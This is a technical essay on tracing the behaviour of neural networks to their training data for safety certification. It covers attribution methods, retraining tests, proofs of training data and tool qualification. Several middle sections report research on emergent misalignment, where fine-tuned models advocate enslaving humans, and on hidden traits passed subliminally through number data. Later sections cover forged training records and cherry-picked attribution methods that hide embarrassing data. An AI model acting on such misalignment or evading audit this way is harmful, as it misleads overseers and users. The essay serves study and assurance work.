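A precision of 35% is far above chance, but it doesn't show how many supporting sentences are missing from the list of ten. On Common Corpus, Sindlinger and colleagues deleted 891,011 sentences to remove the support for 113 facts, or nearly 7,900 per fact. Ten links would cover about one in 790 of the sentences deleted for a fact, though many of those may have taught the model nothing. The methods also searched only a sample of five million sentences, about 3% of the training text, plus the sentences known to support each fact.

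BM25 word search beat every influence method on the reflexive pattern ("himself", "herself"), with 100% precision. This was almost guaranteed, because the two sentences in a pair differ only in the reflexive word, and Sindlinger and colleagues had identified the relevant training sentences by searching for those words. Word search did about as well as the best influence method on the "Which girls ran?" pattern, and worse on the other two patterns and the facts. An influence method can also be right to rank a sentence without a reflexive highly, if that sentence helped.

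The influence methods computed each score by subtracting the influence on the wrong sentence from the influence on the correct one. Without the wrong sentence for comparison, the results for reflexives and for words like "anymore" became much worse. Someone who asks why a model wrote a particular sentence often has no second sentence to compare it with, and would have to invent one.

### Why abilities survive

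Some of the deletions were incomplete. When Sindlinger and colleagues checked their filters by hand, the filter for "There are few cars" had found 78% of the relevant sentences and the one for "Which girls ran?" only 62%. This probably explains why performance on the first pattern, which is common in English and easy to learn, fell so little. When filtering for facts, they kept sentences that mentioned only one of the two names if that name was very frequent, such as France, because deleting them would have changed the whole corpus. Redundancy has a similar effect, for example when a near-copy of a deleted sentence escapes the filter.

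Indirect evidence is harder to record. A model could learn to connect Warsaw with Poland from one sentence that places Chopin in Warsaw and another that calls him Polish, although neither sentence states that connection. A model could also do well by guessing. If Paris occurs more often than any other French city, a model that answers "Paris" to most questions about France will often be right.

*Rewriting History* (2025) tested how much a language model's learning of facts depends on direct statements of them. It took facts that the model got wrong at one saved version and right at the next, and changed the training data between the two. Removing every co-occurrence of the two names in a fact reduced the learning, but accuracy stayed 31 to 67 percentage points above that of always guessing the most common answer. Removing every mention of the names stopped the learning completely, but required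 changing much more of the data. The set of training data that is certain to contain the cause is therefore far larger than the set that states the fact.

The evidence on whether models learn grammar indirectly is mixed. Sindlinger and colleagues cite work by Misra and Mahowald, who removed phrases like "a beautiful five days" from the training text and found that models still accepted them, apparently because of related phrases. They also cite Oba and colleagues, who inserted invented words and found that models learned how to use a word from direct examples but not from indirect ones. The filtered models may therefore have kept their grammar more through leftover sentences than through generalisation.

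The highest-ranked sentences contain many partial cues. For example, "The boy hurt his knee" has the same subject and verb as "The boy hurt himself", and a matching pronoun. For reflexives, models trained on less text had a higher share of top-ranked sentences that contained the pattern itself. Sindlinger and colleagues take this as a sign that larger models draw on more related structures. If that holds at larger scales, it becomes harder to say which data a link should point to, even as the attribution improves.

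For the facts from Wikipedia, 66% of the ten highest-ranked sentences mentioned only one of the two names, and only 19% mentioned both. Some of this imbalance may reflect real influence, since single mentions are far more common and support the kind of guessing described above. Some of it is an artefact of the method, which scales every gradient to the same length and so gives a lone name in a very short sentence more weight than it would otherwise have. About a fifth of the top sentences were fragments with no finite verb, such as "Buenos Aires, October 23."

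A record that lists only direct statements will therefore omit part of the cause, and one that lists every partial cue will be too long to review. The developer could use the shorter list and report how much it fails to explain. For the Common Corpus facts, the record would state that 54% of the correct answers remained correct after the known evidence was removed. Reviewers of certified software already use a similar coverage figure, but they can read the lines of code that are not covered.

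### Effects that the data do not show

With facts and grammar, a person can at least guess what relevant data would look like, but researchers have recently found behaviours for which this fails. One is *emergent misalignment*, in which narrow flawed data leads to wider bad behaviour, and which Kowal and colleagues used in their tests. It appears after *fine-tuning*, which means training a finished model further on a smaller dataset. Betley and colleagues discovered the effect in 2025, when models they had fine-tuned to write insecure code gave malicious advice and advocated enslaving humans. The effect largely disappeared when they presented the same code as teaching material for a security course. A reviewer who read only the code would see no difference between the two datasets.

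Gradients show some connection between the insecure code and the bad behaviour. In *Follow the Gradient*, Reddy, Abbas and colleagues (2026) compared 6,000 insecure programs with 6,000 closely matched secure ones. They scored each program by how similar its gradient was to those of the harmful answers the fine-tuned model later gave. A randomly chosen insecure program scored higher than a randomly chosen secure one 60% of the time for a Qwen model and 87% for a Mistral model, where chance would give 50%. For Qwen, a list of the highest-scoring programs would contain many secure ones, so it would be a poor basis for links. Reddy and colleagues did not retrain without the top programs in this experiment, but the cause is already known from the comparison with secure code.

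They also applied their method to ordinary data. Fine-tuning on harmless instructions can make a model easier to *jailbreak*, that is, to trick into answering harmful requests. From a public set of 939,343 fine-tuning examples, Reddy and colleagues removed the 20% whose gradients were most like those of unsafe answers. Training on the rest reduced the success rate of an automated jailbreak attack by up to 22%. The removed examples included failed attempts to run software tools and arithmetic problems told as stories. Each had a good reason to be in the dataset, so they would have passed as accounted for in a record that relied on reasons.

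The fine-tuning data may be only part of the cause. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) reports that a small set of directions in the model's internal values, present before fine-tuning, carries the broad misbehaviour. When the experimenters blocked these directions during fine-tuning, the rate of broad misalignment fell from 27.7% to zero. When they strengthened them in a model that had never been fine-tuned, the rate rose to as much as 45.4%. A link from the misbehaviour to the insecure code would be correct but incomplete, because it would omit the earlier training that made the behaviour available.

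In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) searched for that earlier training data. In four publicly available models, they identified internal features that could switch the misbehaviour on and off, then ranked one million web documents by how strongly each activated those features. The top documents were largely stories about villains, domination and harmful agency, which seem a plausible source. Fine-tuning on these documents did not reliably produce emergent misalignment, but fine-tuning on questions and answers that a language model had written from the same content did. The documents may still have mattered during the original training, which differs from fine-tuning, but the experiment does not prove that they did.

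Vetter and colleagues had to use a stand-in corpus because the companies behind the four models have not disclosed their training data. This is common. A developer who buys or downloads a model and fine-tunes it has records only for the last stage of its training, so the whole original corpus would be a gap, however good those records are.

According to *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026), researchers still disagree about why narrow data have such broad effects. Some think fine-tuning strengthens a misaligned persona the model already contains. Others point to the intention that the data imply, or to the training process. The explanations rest on different models and datasets, so nobody has yet tested them against one another. If the training process is mainly responsible, a complete explanation would have to include the learning configuration as well as the data.

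### Subliminal learning

In *subliminal learning*, a model picks up a trait from data that have no visible connection with it. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes the basic experiment. The experimenters tell one model, the teacher, that it is obsessed with cats, and have it continue sequences of numbers such as 845, 778, 982. Then they fine-tune a second model, the student, on the teacher's output. The student becomes more likely to say that its favourite animal is the cat. Experimenters normally discard any output that refers to the trait, so a reviewer would find only numbers in the training data.

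Natural text can carry the trait too, even text that contradicts it. *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (2026) trained a student on paraphrases that had been strictly checked for faithfulness to the originals. The student's preference for dolphins rose by 19.1 percentage points when the texts were unrelated to dolphins and by 18.1 points when they contradicted the preference. For eagles, the rises were 11.1 and 12.8 points, respectively.

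Attribution does not depend on what a text appears to be about, so it might succeed here where reading fails. Weckbecker, Jena and colleagues (2026), in *Can Data Attribution Filter Out Subliminal Learning?*, tested this on three models, with three target animals for each. They ranked the number data by estimated influence, trained one student on the top tenth and another on the bottom tenth, and compared how often each named the target animal. They divided the difference by the effect of the whole dataset, so 1 means a difference as large as the full effect and 0 means no difference.

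When Weckbecker and colleagues ranked single tokens with EK-FAC, the results ranged from 0.25 to 1.30. When they ranked whole sequences, the effect was indistinguishable from zero in three of the nine combinations. Simpler gradient methods had no significant effect in more than a third of the settings. With one Qwen model, the ranking worked well for dogs but much less well for elephants, and they found no consistent explanation for such differences. An assessor therefore could not use the method's success with one behaviour to justify accepting it for another.

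The strongest signal came from *divergence tokens*, the places where teachers with different favourite animals would have written different numbers. These tokens make up about a tenth of the data. Finding them requires the other teachers, which a developer who received the numbers from outside will not have. Even a perfect list of these tokens would give a reviewer little to judge. A link to the number 845 meets one half of the test for a training unit, because removing such tokens changes the behaviour, but nobody could say why that number is there rather than another.

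The importance of subliminal learning outside the laboratory is uncertain. Most of the evidence comes from teachers and students built on the same model, and results across different models are mixed. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* attributes the effect to LoRA, a fine-tuning method that trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. Experimenters have also found the effect reliably in OpenAI's models, but OpenAI does not publish how it fine-tunes them. If the paper is right, the effect would still matter to the many developers who use LoRA.

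The most useful record here may simply be which model generated the data. *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* suggests tracking this and testing that model for unwanted traits. This record can't prove that the numbers caused the preference, but a reviewer would learn far more from "written by a model that was told to love cats" than from the numbers themselves.

### Listing what nobody can explain

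On this evidence, a complete record linking training data to behaviour is out of reach for large language models and would be hard to achieve even for small ones. DO-178C's rule for derived requirements could be used to handle the gaps. Under that rule, a developer could leave a model's behaviour unexplained but would have to record it and report it to the safety engineers.

Suppose a pedestrian detector misses 9% of people in yellow raincoats and 3% of everyone else (the figures are invented). The developer removes the 200 images ranked highest as causes and retrains the detector, which still misses 8% of people in yellow raincoats. The entry would contain these three figures, the test conditions, and the data that seem to explain the small improvement. The safety engineers would then consider what happens if a car fails to detect someone in a raincoat, and whether a radar sensor would detect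 the person anyway.

Engineers can often judge whether an unexplained behaviour is acceptable without knowing its cause. In the overspeed example, the engineers who examined LLR-2 needed to know how long it delayed the warning, and could have judged that delay acceptable even if the designer had forgotten the reason for it. The cause matters more when they have to decide how far a problem extends. If nobody knows whether yellow cloth, rain or reflections caused the problem, the engineers have to assume the cause that affects the most situations and restrict the system in all wet weather, or test each possibility separately. Avoiding these broader restrictions and extra tests is a reason to look for the explanation.

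A derived requirement in DO-178C comes with a reason because a person wrote it for some purpose, but an unexplained behaviour has no author, so the developer can only describe the attempts to find a reason. An assessor would have to judge whether these attempts were serious, much as the 61508 Association's guide calls for more systematic evidence at higher integrity levels. Otherwise a developer could list every awkward behaviour as unexplained after one quick search.

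The list should also have a section for data. An image with no known effect and no reason for being in the training set resembles extraneous code, and the developer would usually delete it before the final training run. The developer can't do this with data that nobody can inspect, such as the original corpus of a purchased model, but can list the corpus as a single unexplained item, with whatever the supplier discloses about it. The safety engineers would then have to treat every behaviour of the purchased model as potentially unexplained.

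### Whether the list can be complete

Source code is finite, so a reviewer who compares every line with the requirements can eventually list all the lines that serve none of them. Training data are finite too, so in principle a developer can list every item that has no reason to be there. Nobody can go through a model's behaviours in the same way, because a behaviour is a pattern that somebody notices across many inputs, and no file contains every behaviour.

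Emergent misalignment illustrates the problem. Vetter and colleagues tested for it by asking each model eight open-ended questions, 30 times each. Between 17% and 35% of the answers from their badly fine-tuned models were misaligned, so the behaviour was not rare or well hidden. But a team fine-tuning a coding assistant would normally test the code it writes, and before Betley and colleagues published their result, the team would have had no reason to ask such questions, so its list of unexplained behaviours would have been empty.

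It is possible to know about a phenomenon and still miss cases of it. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) reports that a teacher's trait can appear in the student as a different one, so tests for the original trait can miss the effect. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) points out that existing ways of preventing subliminal learning require the developer to know which trait is being transferred, and proposes a method for discovering the transfer without that knowledge.

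Certified software has a weaker form of the same difficulty, because engineers can never be sure they have found every hazard. Conventional projects at least have structural coverage, which sometimes reveals a forgotten requirement, but structural coverage means little for a neural network.

A developer could estimate what is missing in two ways, although both have limits. One is to have two teams search for unexpected behaviours separately. If one team finds 20 and the other 15, with 5 in common, the second team has rediscovered a quarter of the first team's findings. This suggests that it found about a quarter of everything there is, so the total would be

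$$\frac{20 \times 15}{5} = 60.$$

The teams have found 30 behaviours between them, which leaves about 30 unknown. Ecologists estimate animal populations by the same method, called capture-recapture. It assumes that every behaviour is equally easy to find. In practice some are conspicuous and both teams find them, which increases the overlap and makes the estimate too low.

The other way is to fix the list and then examine a fresh random sample of the system's use. If 3,000 cases reveal no behaviour that is missing from the list, the developer can say with 95% confidence that unlisted behaviours occur in fewer than about one case in 1,000, because

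$$0.999^{3000} \approx 0.05.$$

If people use a system a million times a day, this bound still allows up to 1,000 such events daily. The bound also holds only for use that resembles the sample, so it does not cover behaviour that appears only in unusual conditions or when somebody deliberately provokes it. Reviewers may also fail to recognise a new behaviour when they see one.

Because the list of training data is finite, a developer can go through each source, ask what else a model might learn from it, and add a test. Text generated by another model would call for tests of that model's known traits, and deliberately flawed examples would call for questions on unrelated subjects. Before 2025, this method would not have led anybody to test whether a model trained on insecure code would advocate enslaving humans. It would now, and developers can add more tests as they discover similar effects.

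The prospects are much better for a network with a narrow output. The pedestrian detector can only draw boxes, so it can miss a person, report one who is not there, or put the box in the wrong place. The team still has to find out which images lead to these errors, and a domain coverage model divides the possible images into parts that the team can work through. A part that nobody thought of, such as the tram stop, will still be missing. But the team knows what an error looks like, whereas someone testing a language model first has to think of the question.

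## Checking that a link is true

A list of links can cover all the training data and still contain false links. Suppose the record for the pedestrian detector attributes the missed bicycle to 40 training images in which somebody had labelled a person pushing a bicycle as background. The developer may never have trained the delivered detector on those images, or the images may have been in the training set without causing the miss. The program that computed the link may also contain a fault, which would cast doubt on all its other links. An assessor needs separate evidence on each point, because even a perfect data record can't show that the images caused the miss, and a successful retraining test on one link is weak evidence that the program works.

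### Proofs of training data

The simplest protection for a data record is a *hash*, a short number computed from a file that changes if anyone alters the file. A developer who hands over the hashes when training begins can't swap the files later without someone noticing. *Protecting the integrity of the training procedure of neural networks* (2020) uses hashes to let a verifier check a whole training run or selected parts of it. The check shows only that the developer used the stated data, so it wouldn't catch the 40 mislabelled images if the stated data included them.

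*Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) named the general problem *Proof-of-Training-Data*: a developer must convince a verifier that particular data produced particular weights, and the verifier doesn't assume the developer is honest. In their scheme, the developer hands over a transcript containing the data in order, the code, the settings and the weights saved along the way. Repeating every run in full would take a government as much computing as all the developers together, so the verifier repeats only a few segments and checks that each ends close to the recorded weights.

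For the remaining segments, the verifier uses the fact that a language model briefly overfits text it has just been trained on. If the model was trained on certain passages in segment 12, as the developer claims, its loss on them should fall unusually far by the end of that segment. These checks can add as little as 1.3% to the original run's computation.

A dishonest developer can also prepare a transcript that passes a replay, either by starting from weights that are already close to the finished ones or by constructing batches of data that push the weights in the wanted direction. *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice* (2024) describes the result as a model with two acceptable histories, one that includes a training example and one that does not. Choi and colleagues counter this by making the developer commit to the random seed and the data order in advance. They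 call their methods heuristic and expect a verifier to miss a false record that differs from the truth in only a few items. A record that is wrong about 40 of 10,000 images would fall into this category.

*Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) adds that the protocol does not suit reinforcement learning, where nobody knows all the data before training starts. It also lists verifying that a model was *not* trained on something as an unsolved problem.

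Liu and Sharma (2026) have since made progress on both additions and omissions in *Training Witnesses*. At every training step, their software fingerprints the weights, the optimizer's internal state and the data batch, and adds the fingerprints to a signed chain in which each entry depends on the one before. It replays about 1% of the steps, picked at random, to check that the declared update leads from one recorded state to the next. This lengthened training by at most 19% on a model with 2 billion weights.

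The replay rate limits what the software can catch. If a developer uses undeclared data in $k$ steps, the probability that none of them is replayed is $0.99^k$. A single altered step goes undetected 99% of the time, and the chance of detection reaches 95% only at about 300 altered steps. Liu and Sharma caught changes with near certainty at the rates that other researchers have found effective poisoning requires, but they would probably miss a handful of images in one batch. Their scheme also depends on a small program that runs on the developer's machines and signs the entries. They disguise its code and assume that the developer can't forge or modify it, which an assessor might not accept for a flight-control function.

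That assumption could be removed with a *zero-knowledge proof*, a cryptographic technique for proving a statement about private data or weights without revealing them. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey, describes a system called ZkAudit, in which the developer commits to a dataset and a set of weights and proves that training on that dataset produced those weights. Auditors can later request any calculation on the committed data and weights. The obstacle is speed. Liu and Sharma cite a system that needs up to a second to prove each update of a model with 10 million weights. If the time grew in proportion to model size, proving 100,000 updates of a model with a billion weights could take nearly four months.

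*zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) avoids this computation by proving only the model's loss on test sequences. The developer commits to the finished weights, the auditor then picks the sequences, and the developer proves the model's loss on them. For models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion weights, the proof took 41 to 59 seconds for the operations it covered. An assessor could use the proof to confirm a test result without seeing the weights, but it contains no evidence about the training data.

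Secrecy matters less in certification than in most of these proposals, because an applicant already has to provide supporting data on request. For a network as small as the runway-sign reader, repeating the training run from the hashed files would probably be enough to show that it was trained on them. Showing that particular files caused a particular behaviour is much harder.

### Removing the data and training again

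Counterfactual retraining tests a link directly. For the 40 images, the developer would:

1. write down the expected result, such as a fall of at least one percentage point in the share of people with bicycles that the detector misses;
2. train several detectors on all the data, each with a different random seed;
3. train as many without the 40 images;
4. train as many without 40 images picked at random;
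5. compare the averages.

The random removals show the effect of losing 40 arbitrary images. *Scaling Influence Functions in LLMs through Eigenbasis-Corrected One-Bit Gradient Projection* (2026) includes this kind of control in its tests on GPT-2.

The developer needs several detectors because of training noise. Two detectors with the same training data start from different random weights and see the images in a different order, so one might miss 8% of people with bicycles and the other 12%. If the results vary between seeds with a standard deviation $\sigma$, the number of runs $n$ in each arm of the comparison that can reveal a true effect $\delta$ is about

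$$n = \frac{2\,(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,\sigma^2}{\delta^2}.$$

The 1.96 corresponds to 95% confidence, and the 0.84 to an 80% chance of detecting an effect of that size. If results vary by 2 points between seeds, the formula gives these figures.

| True effect of removing the images | Runs in each arm |
|---|---|
| 4 points | 4 |
| 2 points | 16 |
| 1 point | 63 |
| 0.1 points | 6,272 |

The formula is somewhat optimistic for very small numbers of runs. The looser rule for choosing training units, a change larger than $2\sigma\sqrt{2/m}$, needs only 32 runs in each arm for a one-point threshold, but a developer who followed it would miss a real one-point effect about half the time.

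The developer can reduce the number of runs by matching seeds, which means training each pair of detectors from the same starting weights with the data in the same order. If the paired results correlate at 0.8, each arm needs about 13 runs instead of 63. The benefit disappears if a small change early in training grows until the two runs have little in common.

In the extreme case, a researcher repeats a training run exactly, leaving out a single item. Liu and colleagues did this for models with 124 million, 1.5 billion and 7 billion weights. They removed 50 training sequences one at a time and compared the resulting changes in loss with the predictions of several attribution methods. On the smallest model, GPT-2, an unrolling method that follows the AdamW optimizer reached a rank correlation of 0.845, and MAGIC reached 0.833. These correlations are high, but the runs were very short. One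 pass through 512 sequences in batches of 32 takes only 16 updates. The researchers also switched off dropout, a common source of randomness in training, and used high-precision arithmetic to measure such small changes.

In online reinforcement learning, the effect of removing a single sample can be too weak to test because it is extremely small compared with the noise, according to *RL-IF* (2026). The paper's experiment therefore removes random subsets of 4,096 samples. With 100 subsets and 32 retrainings for each, evaluating scores on one task takes 3,200 retrainings.

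### The linear datamodeling score

Researchers usually grade an attribution method by testing its predictions for many random subsets of the training data. They draw, say, 100 random halves, train models on each, and add up the attribution scores of the examples in each half. The *linear datamodeling score* is the rank correlation between these sums and the trained models' results, averaged over many queries. A score of 1 means the method ranked the halves correctly for every query.

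There are six ways to choose half of the numbers 1, 2, 3 and 10. The table uses the influence estimates for that example, with their signs reversed because they now describe including a number instead of removing it.

| Training pair | Sum of influence scores | Prediction after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | −1.25 | 1.5 |
| 1 and 3 | −1.00 | 2 |
| 2 and 3 | −0.75 | 2.5 |
| 1 and 10 | 0.75 | 5.5 |
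| 2 and 10 | 1.00 | 6 |
| 3 and 10 | 1.25 | 6.5 |

Both columns rise together, so the influence function gets a perfect score. But its estimates put the prediction without the 10 at 2.5, above the limit of 2.25, when the actual prediction is 2, which is within the limit. A correlation ignores the size of an effect, but a record that has to explain why a requirement was violated depends on it.

Training noise also distorts the score. Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse (2026), in *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution*, measured this by training models repeatedly on the same subsets. They divided the variance between seeds by the variance between subsets to get a noise-to-signal ratio $\lambda$. If a method's true correlation is $\rho$ and the researcher averages $R$ seeds for each subset, the expected score is

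$$\frac{\rho}{\sqrt{1 + \lambda/R}}.$$

For the image classifier in their tests, $\lambda$ was 3.43, so the seed had a larger effect on a typical query than the choice of which half of the data to use. Putting $\rho = 1$ into the formula gives the best score that a flawless method could expect. (It applies to ordinary correlation, which differed from rank correlation by at most about 0.02 in their tests.)

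| Model and task | Noise-to-signal ratio | Best score, 1 seed | Best score, 5 seeds | Best score, 20 seeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-9, small colour images | 3.43 | 0.48 | 0.77 | 0.92 |
| BERT, matching questions to answers | 0.19 | 0.92 | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| GPT-2, Wikipedia text | 0.39 | 0.85 | 0.96 | 0.99 |

An assessor who reads that a method scored 0.48 on an image classifier can't tell whether the method is poor or the test was too small. Vary and colleagues estimate the noise from as few as two seeds per subset and correct for it. With a related calculation, they reproduced the usual five-seed score with two to five times fewer retrainings. They still needed many models to establish this, 12,000 for the image classifier alone. They published the results, so other researchers can grade a new method without repeating the runs, but only on the same models and data.

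For GPT-2, EK-FAC scored a correlation of 0.464 with five seeds and the average of ten attribution models. If the scores and results roughly follow a joint normal distribution, as Vary and colleagues found they do, the method would order two random halves of the data correctly about two times in three. That is useful to an engineer deciding where to look, but an assessor would be unlikely to accept a requirements trace with a third of its entries wrong.

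The test also uses random halves of the training data, while a link usually concerns one small group of examples. *Tensor Network Datamodels for Training Data Attribution* (2026) points out that training data, such as two near-identical batches of mislabelled images, can have joint effects that individual scores do not retain. Two quite different patterns of influence can therefore produce the same scores and predictions. Yu and colleagues warn that retraining results are noisy, so closer agreement with them does not guarantee that a method will retrieve the right documents.

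### The tail-patch score

For a model too large to retrain, researchers sometimes use the *tail-patch score*. They take the finished model, train it for one more step on the examples that a method ranked highest, and see how much the probability of the output changes. Berdoz and colleagues use the absolute change,

$$\tau_k = \frac{|p - p_k|}{p},$$

where $p$ is the probability before the step and $p_k$ the probability after a step on the $k$ highest-ranked examples. They tested two small models, one trained on Wikipedia abstracts and one on literary texts. For the ten highest-ranked examples, the average changes were as follows.

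| Method | Wikipedia abstracts | Literary texts |
|---|---|---|
| Random examples | 8.8% | 50.0% |
| Word search (BM25) | 57.0% | 103.0% |
| TrackStar | 8.9% | 56.2% |
| Text-embedding search | 29.9% | 215.8% |
| Berdoz and colleagues' method | 77.7% | 355.1% |

TrackStar did little better than random selection on the tail-patch score. Word search did much better, although it does not use the model, which suggests a weakness in the score. The score measures how much the finished model would learn from a passage now. A passage that was never in the training data can therefore score high, and one the model has thoroughly learned may score low because little is left to learn from it.

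The tail-patch score also favours the method that Berdoz and colleagues propose, because to a first approximation both depend on the same product of two gradients. Their method trains the model on the output and measures the effect on the training examples, while the score does the reverse. They also checked the ranking by retraining from scratch without the 20, 50 or 100 highest-ranked examples, and the loss rose most when they removed the examples chosen by their own method. This is better evidence but covers only four generated sentences, too few to separate modest differences between methods from training noise.

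### Where the estimates go wrong

Deng and colleagues identify three sources of error in unrolling methods. The formula may not match the optimizer that trained the model. Even if it does, it approximates the effect of each change as linear. Graphics processors also introduce small arithmetic differences that even full retraining can't avoid, though Deng and colleagues estimate that the resulting error is small.

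The linear approximation is the hardest to avoid. Its error grows with the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, and with the number of steps left after the example appears. The table shows how well the scores agreed with exact replays.

| Model | Learning rate | Formula for AdamW | Formula for plain steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small image network, handwritten digits | 0.001 | 0.09 | 0.02 |
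| The same network | 0.00001 | 0.79 | 0.53 |
| GPT-2, Wikipedia text | 0.0001 | 0.73 | 0.37 |
| GPT-2, Wikipedia text | 0.00001 | 0.84 | 0.48 |
| Llama with 1 billion weights, instructions | 0.000006 | 0.28 | 0.16 |
| The same Llama | 0.0000005 | 0.67 | 0.33 |

The same method on the same Llama model had a correlation of 0.28 or 0.67, depending on the learning rate. A published correlation is therefore a poor guide to how well the method will work on another project, even one with the same network. Lowering the learning rate to get better links would also change the detector, perhaps for the worse. Deng and colleagues estimate the error from the original run, without retraining. The correlation between their estimate and the size of the true error was between 0.83 and 0.89. A developer could put this estimate beside each link. Retraining takes a lot of compute, so the assessor could then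 use it to check the links most likely to be wrong.

If independent methods gave the same answer, an assessor might have some reason to trust it. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (Schoenegger and Roth, 2026) compared 12 methods on 35 fine-tuned models with up to 8 billion weights. The methods fell into four families, based on gradients, the model's internal values, text embeddings from a separate model, or word overlap. Methods from different families generally ranked the training documents quite differently, and the correlation between gradient and embedding methods was negligible. This pattern varied little between models.

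They also tested whether one method's scores could predict which of two documents another method would rank higher. Guessing gives 50%. Accuracy was consistently above 75% only when both methods came from the same family. Across families, only pairings of a word-overlap method with an embedding method exceeded 65%.

In one of their results, simple gradient methods and an influence function predicted each other's pairwise choices well, yet the average correlation between the rankings was negligible. The test fits a separate model for each query, and with a single score as input, this model can only keep the other method's order or reverse it. The two methods therefore probably agreed on some queries and gave nearly opposite rankings on others, which should worry anyone who needs to know whether an image helped or harmed.

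Schoenegger and Roth did not retrain without the high-ranking documents, so we can't tell from their study which family of methods is closest to the truth. Agreement within a family is weak evidence because methods that share an approximation share its errors.

### Auditing a sample of links

An assessor who can't check every link could check a random sample, as FAA reviewers do with requirements traces. If a share $q$ of the links is false, the chance that $n$ random links are all true is $(1-q)^n$. Since

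$$0.95^{59} \approx 0.048 \qquad\text{and}\qquad 0.99^{299} \approx 0.0495,$$

If a sample of 59 links contains no false ones, then with 95% confidence fewer than 5% of all the links are false. Lowering that limit to 1% takes a sample of 299 with no false links. The sample has to be random, so it can't follow the 61508 Association's advice to weight sampling towards troublesome areas.

A reviewer might need an hour to follow one thread through a requirements trace. Each attribution link needs its own set of retrainings. At 63 runs for each link, plus 63 on the full data that serve for all of them, the developer would need

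$$63 + 59 \times 63 = 3{,}780$$

runs for the smaller sample and 18,900 for the larger, without the random removals. This is conceivable for a network that trains in minutes. For a large language model, it is not.

Even these figures are too low. With an 80% chance of detecting each real effect, about 12 of 59 true links would fail the check by bad luck, so an entirely correct record would almost never pass. To give it a 95% chance of passing, the developer would need about 208 runs per arm, or about 12,500 in all.

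The assessor could instead accept some failures and estimate the share of true links. Suppose true links pass 80% of the time, false ones pass 2.5% of the time by luck, and 45 of the 59 pass. The estimated share of true links is

$$\frac{45/59 - 0.025}{0.80 - 0.025} \approx 0.95,$$

with an uncertainty of about 14 points either way. This might be enough to reject a very bad record. It couldn't establish that a record is good.

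### Qualifying the attribution tool

Sampling tests the links in one record, while *tool qualification* assesses the program that produced them. The standards require more evidence for programs whose mistakes could do more harm.

DO-178C requires a tool to be qualified when it replaces, reduces or automates one of the standard's activities and nobody verifies its output. Its companion, DO-330, sets objectives for five tool qualification levels. The requirements for TQL-1 are about as demanding as those for Level A software. At TQL-5, the user mainly has to show that the tool meets its operational requirements in the environment where the project uses it.

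Under ISO 26262, the developer first judges whether a fault in the tool could introduce an error into the product or fail to detect one. If so, the developer judges how likely the rest of the process is to catch the mistake. These judgments determine the *tool confidence level*, from TCL1, which needs no qualification, to TCL3.

IEC 61508 sorts software tools into three classes. A T1 tool, such as a text editor, produces nothing that contributes to the executable code. A T2 tool supports testing or verification and could miss a defect. A T3 tool, such as a compiler, produces output that contributes to the executable code.

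None of the three standards mentions attribution tools, so a developer would have to agree on the classification with the assessor. The classification would probably depend on how the tool is used.

| Use of the scores | DO-178C | ISO 26262 | IEC 61508 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineers look for ideas and verify every conclusion in other ways | No qualification | TCL1 | T2, with little reliance on the tool |
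| Reviewers read only the highest-ranked images | TQL-5, or TQL-4 at Levels A and B if the scores also justify reducing other checks | TCL3, unless later steps would catch a miss | T2 |
| The developer deletes low-scoring images before the final training run | TQL-1 to TQL-4, according to the software level | TCL3, unless later steps would catch an error | T3 |

In the last row the tool affects the product itself, because deleting images changes the weights.

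The middle row covers the pedestrian detector under ISO 26262. The intended use is to find training images that make the detector miss people. Reviewers examine only the 500 highest-ranked of the 10,000 images.

The dangerous error is an omission. If the tool ranks the 40 mislabelled images below 500th place, nobody looks at them and the detector keeps missing people with bicycles. Retraining would reveal that a highly ranked image was innocent, but the team wouldn't know to retrain without images that the tool failed to report. Tests might reveal the failure if the test set has enough images of people pushing bicycles. An assessor would probably have low confidence that later steps would catch the error, and would therefore classify the tool as TCL3.

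At ASIL C and D, ISO 26262 recommends two ways of qualifying a TCL3 tool above the others. The developer can validate the tool against its specification, or the tool's maker can develop it under a safety standard. Validation needs a testable specification. For example, it could require that if at least 40 images share a labelling error that raises the miss rate for some group of pedestrians by one point or more, the tool must rank at least 10 of them among the first 500.

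The team can test this by planting errors. For each test, it mislabels a different group of images, trains a detector on the altered dataset and runs the tool. If the team plants 59 errors and the tool finds them all, the team can claim that the tool misses fewer than 5% of errors of this kind. Each test also needs its own retraining runs to check that the planted error raises the detector's miss rate by a percentage point.

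An attribution tool's success with planted errors may not carry over to real ones. When engineers qualify a tool that measures structural coverage, they can work out the right answer for any test program by reading it. For an attribution tool, they know the answer only for errors they planted, and real errors may be spread more thinly or look less alike. Similarly, Weckbecker and colleagues found that success with one subliminal preference did not always carry over to another. Nobody has a collection of natural failures with known causes in the data, and building one would require retraining, which gives noisy results.

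Qualification would also cover only one version of the tool with fixed settings. Liu and colleagues' method can keep 512 or 8,192 gradient entries per layer, and keeping 8,192 improved the correlation with exact replays on all three models. A developer who qualified the tool with 8,192 entries and then switched to 512 for speed would have to qualify it again.

### Manipulating the result

Mistakes are only part of the problem, because developers also have an interest in what the record shows. Schoenegger and Roth warn that someone acting in bad faith could choose the attribution method that supports a claim after others had failed to. The low agreement between families makes this easy. Suppose that each method has a one in five chance of leaving an embarrassing data source out of its list. If the developer tries one method from each of the four families, and their mistakes are independent,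 the chance that at least one list omits the source is

$$1 - 0.8^4 \approx 0.59.$$

The developer can also vary a method's settings, such as the damping, the compression or, in TrackStar, the other queries in the batch, and each variation is another chance to get a convenient answer. The plan that the assessor reviews at the start should therefore fix the method, software version, settings and queries as well as the cutoff, and the developer should have to report any other method tried. Certified projects already work this way with their verification plans.

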